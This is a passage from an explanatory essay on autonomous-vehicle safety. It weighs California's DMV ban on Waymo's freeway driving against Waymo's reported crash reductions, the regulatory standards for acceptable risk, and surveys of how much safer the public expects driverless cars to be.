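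The fourth is the main British criterion for acceptable risk, which requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose that slowing down near roadworks would cost the operators $2 million a year in lost time and prevent 30 of the 40 injuries. That is about $67,000 per injury prevented, so a regulator would very probably require the cars to slow down, however good their average safety already was. But if no affordable measure existed, this standard could permit the doubled risk that the European recommendation rules out.

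### California's ban and the 95% figure

In November 2026, Scripps News reported that California's DMV had called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety". The same report cited Waymo data showing 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. Both can be true, mainly because Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and the ban covers freeways.

The DMV's finding and the published crash reduction also concern different events. The DMV based its finding on repeated incursions into construction zones where people were working, according to CBS News, and most of these add nothing to a crash count. If the cars had seriously injured five freeway workers, the published reduction would still be 95%, because the comparison excludes freeways. Even if Waymo had included those five, its record would show eight serious crashes instead of three, against the 58 its benchmark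 predicts, which is a reduction of 86%.

Waymo's reply that the November encounters on Route 101 hurt nobody is weak evidence that they were safe. There were at least 24 known incidents in closed lanes and ramps from April to November. Even if none of them hurt anyone, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in eight on the chance of injury per incident. The bound is actually higher because several cars entered the same closure on the same day, so their outcomes are not independent.

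The legal test differs as well. Koopman and Widen's *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that NHTSA acts on specific defects and has not historically weighed a vehicle's overall effect on safety. California's finding also concerns a specific fault. One gap in this approach is that a car with an unusually high crash rate can escape a recall if nobody can identify the reason.

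None of this shows that Waymo's cars endanger road workers more than human drivers do. People also drive into closed lanes, and the DMV's statement gave no human rate for comparison. The case against Waymo is strongest under the competence standard, because a careful driver who sees cones and work lights stays out. Under the ban, some passengers will travel the same freeways with a human driver instead, and if Waymo's cars are much safer there overall, more people will get hurt. There is no freeway comparison yet, so nobody can calculate that effect, and the argument from lives saved cannot settle the matter. The DMV restricted only the roads where the problem occurred, so Waymo can still drive where the evidence of its safety is good.

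### How much safer the public wants the cars to be

Few surveys put a number on how much safer automated cars must be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, in which people found the cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers and broadly acceptable if they were a hundred times as safe. Waymo's own figures for surface streets put its cars between these thresholds, at about 6 times as safe for all injury crashes and 19 times for serious ones. The thresholds are rough, because answers depend on how a survey describes the risk, and most people in 2018 had never seen a driverless car.

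Fear has persisted since then. Koopman cites an early 2025 survey by AAA, the American motoring association, in which most respondents were afraid of self-driving technology. Slotkin reports that people who have ridden in such cars are far more confident in them than people who have not. Riding may reassure people, but those who already trust the cars are also more likely to try one.

Slotkin attributes much of the demand for a large margin to bias. Nearly all drivers believe they are better than average, so they compare the car with an idealised version of themselves. People also lose confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. But the demand is reasonable for some drivers. Someone who never drives drunk or tired has a below-average risk, and would be less safe in a car that is only slightly safer than the average driver.
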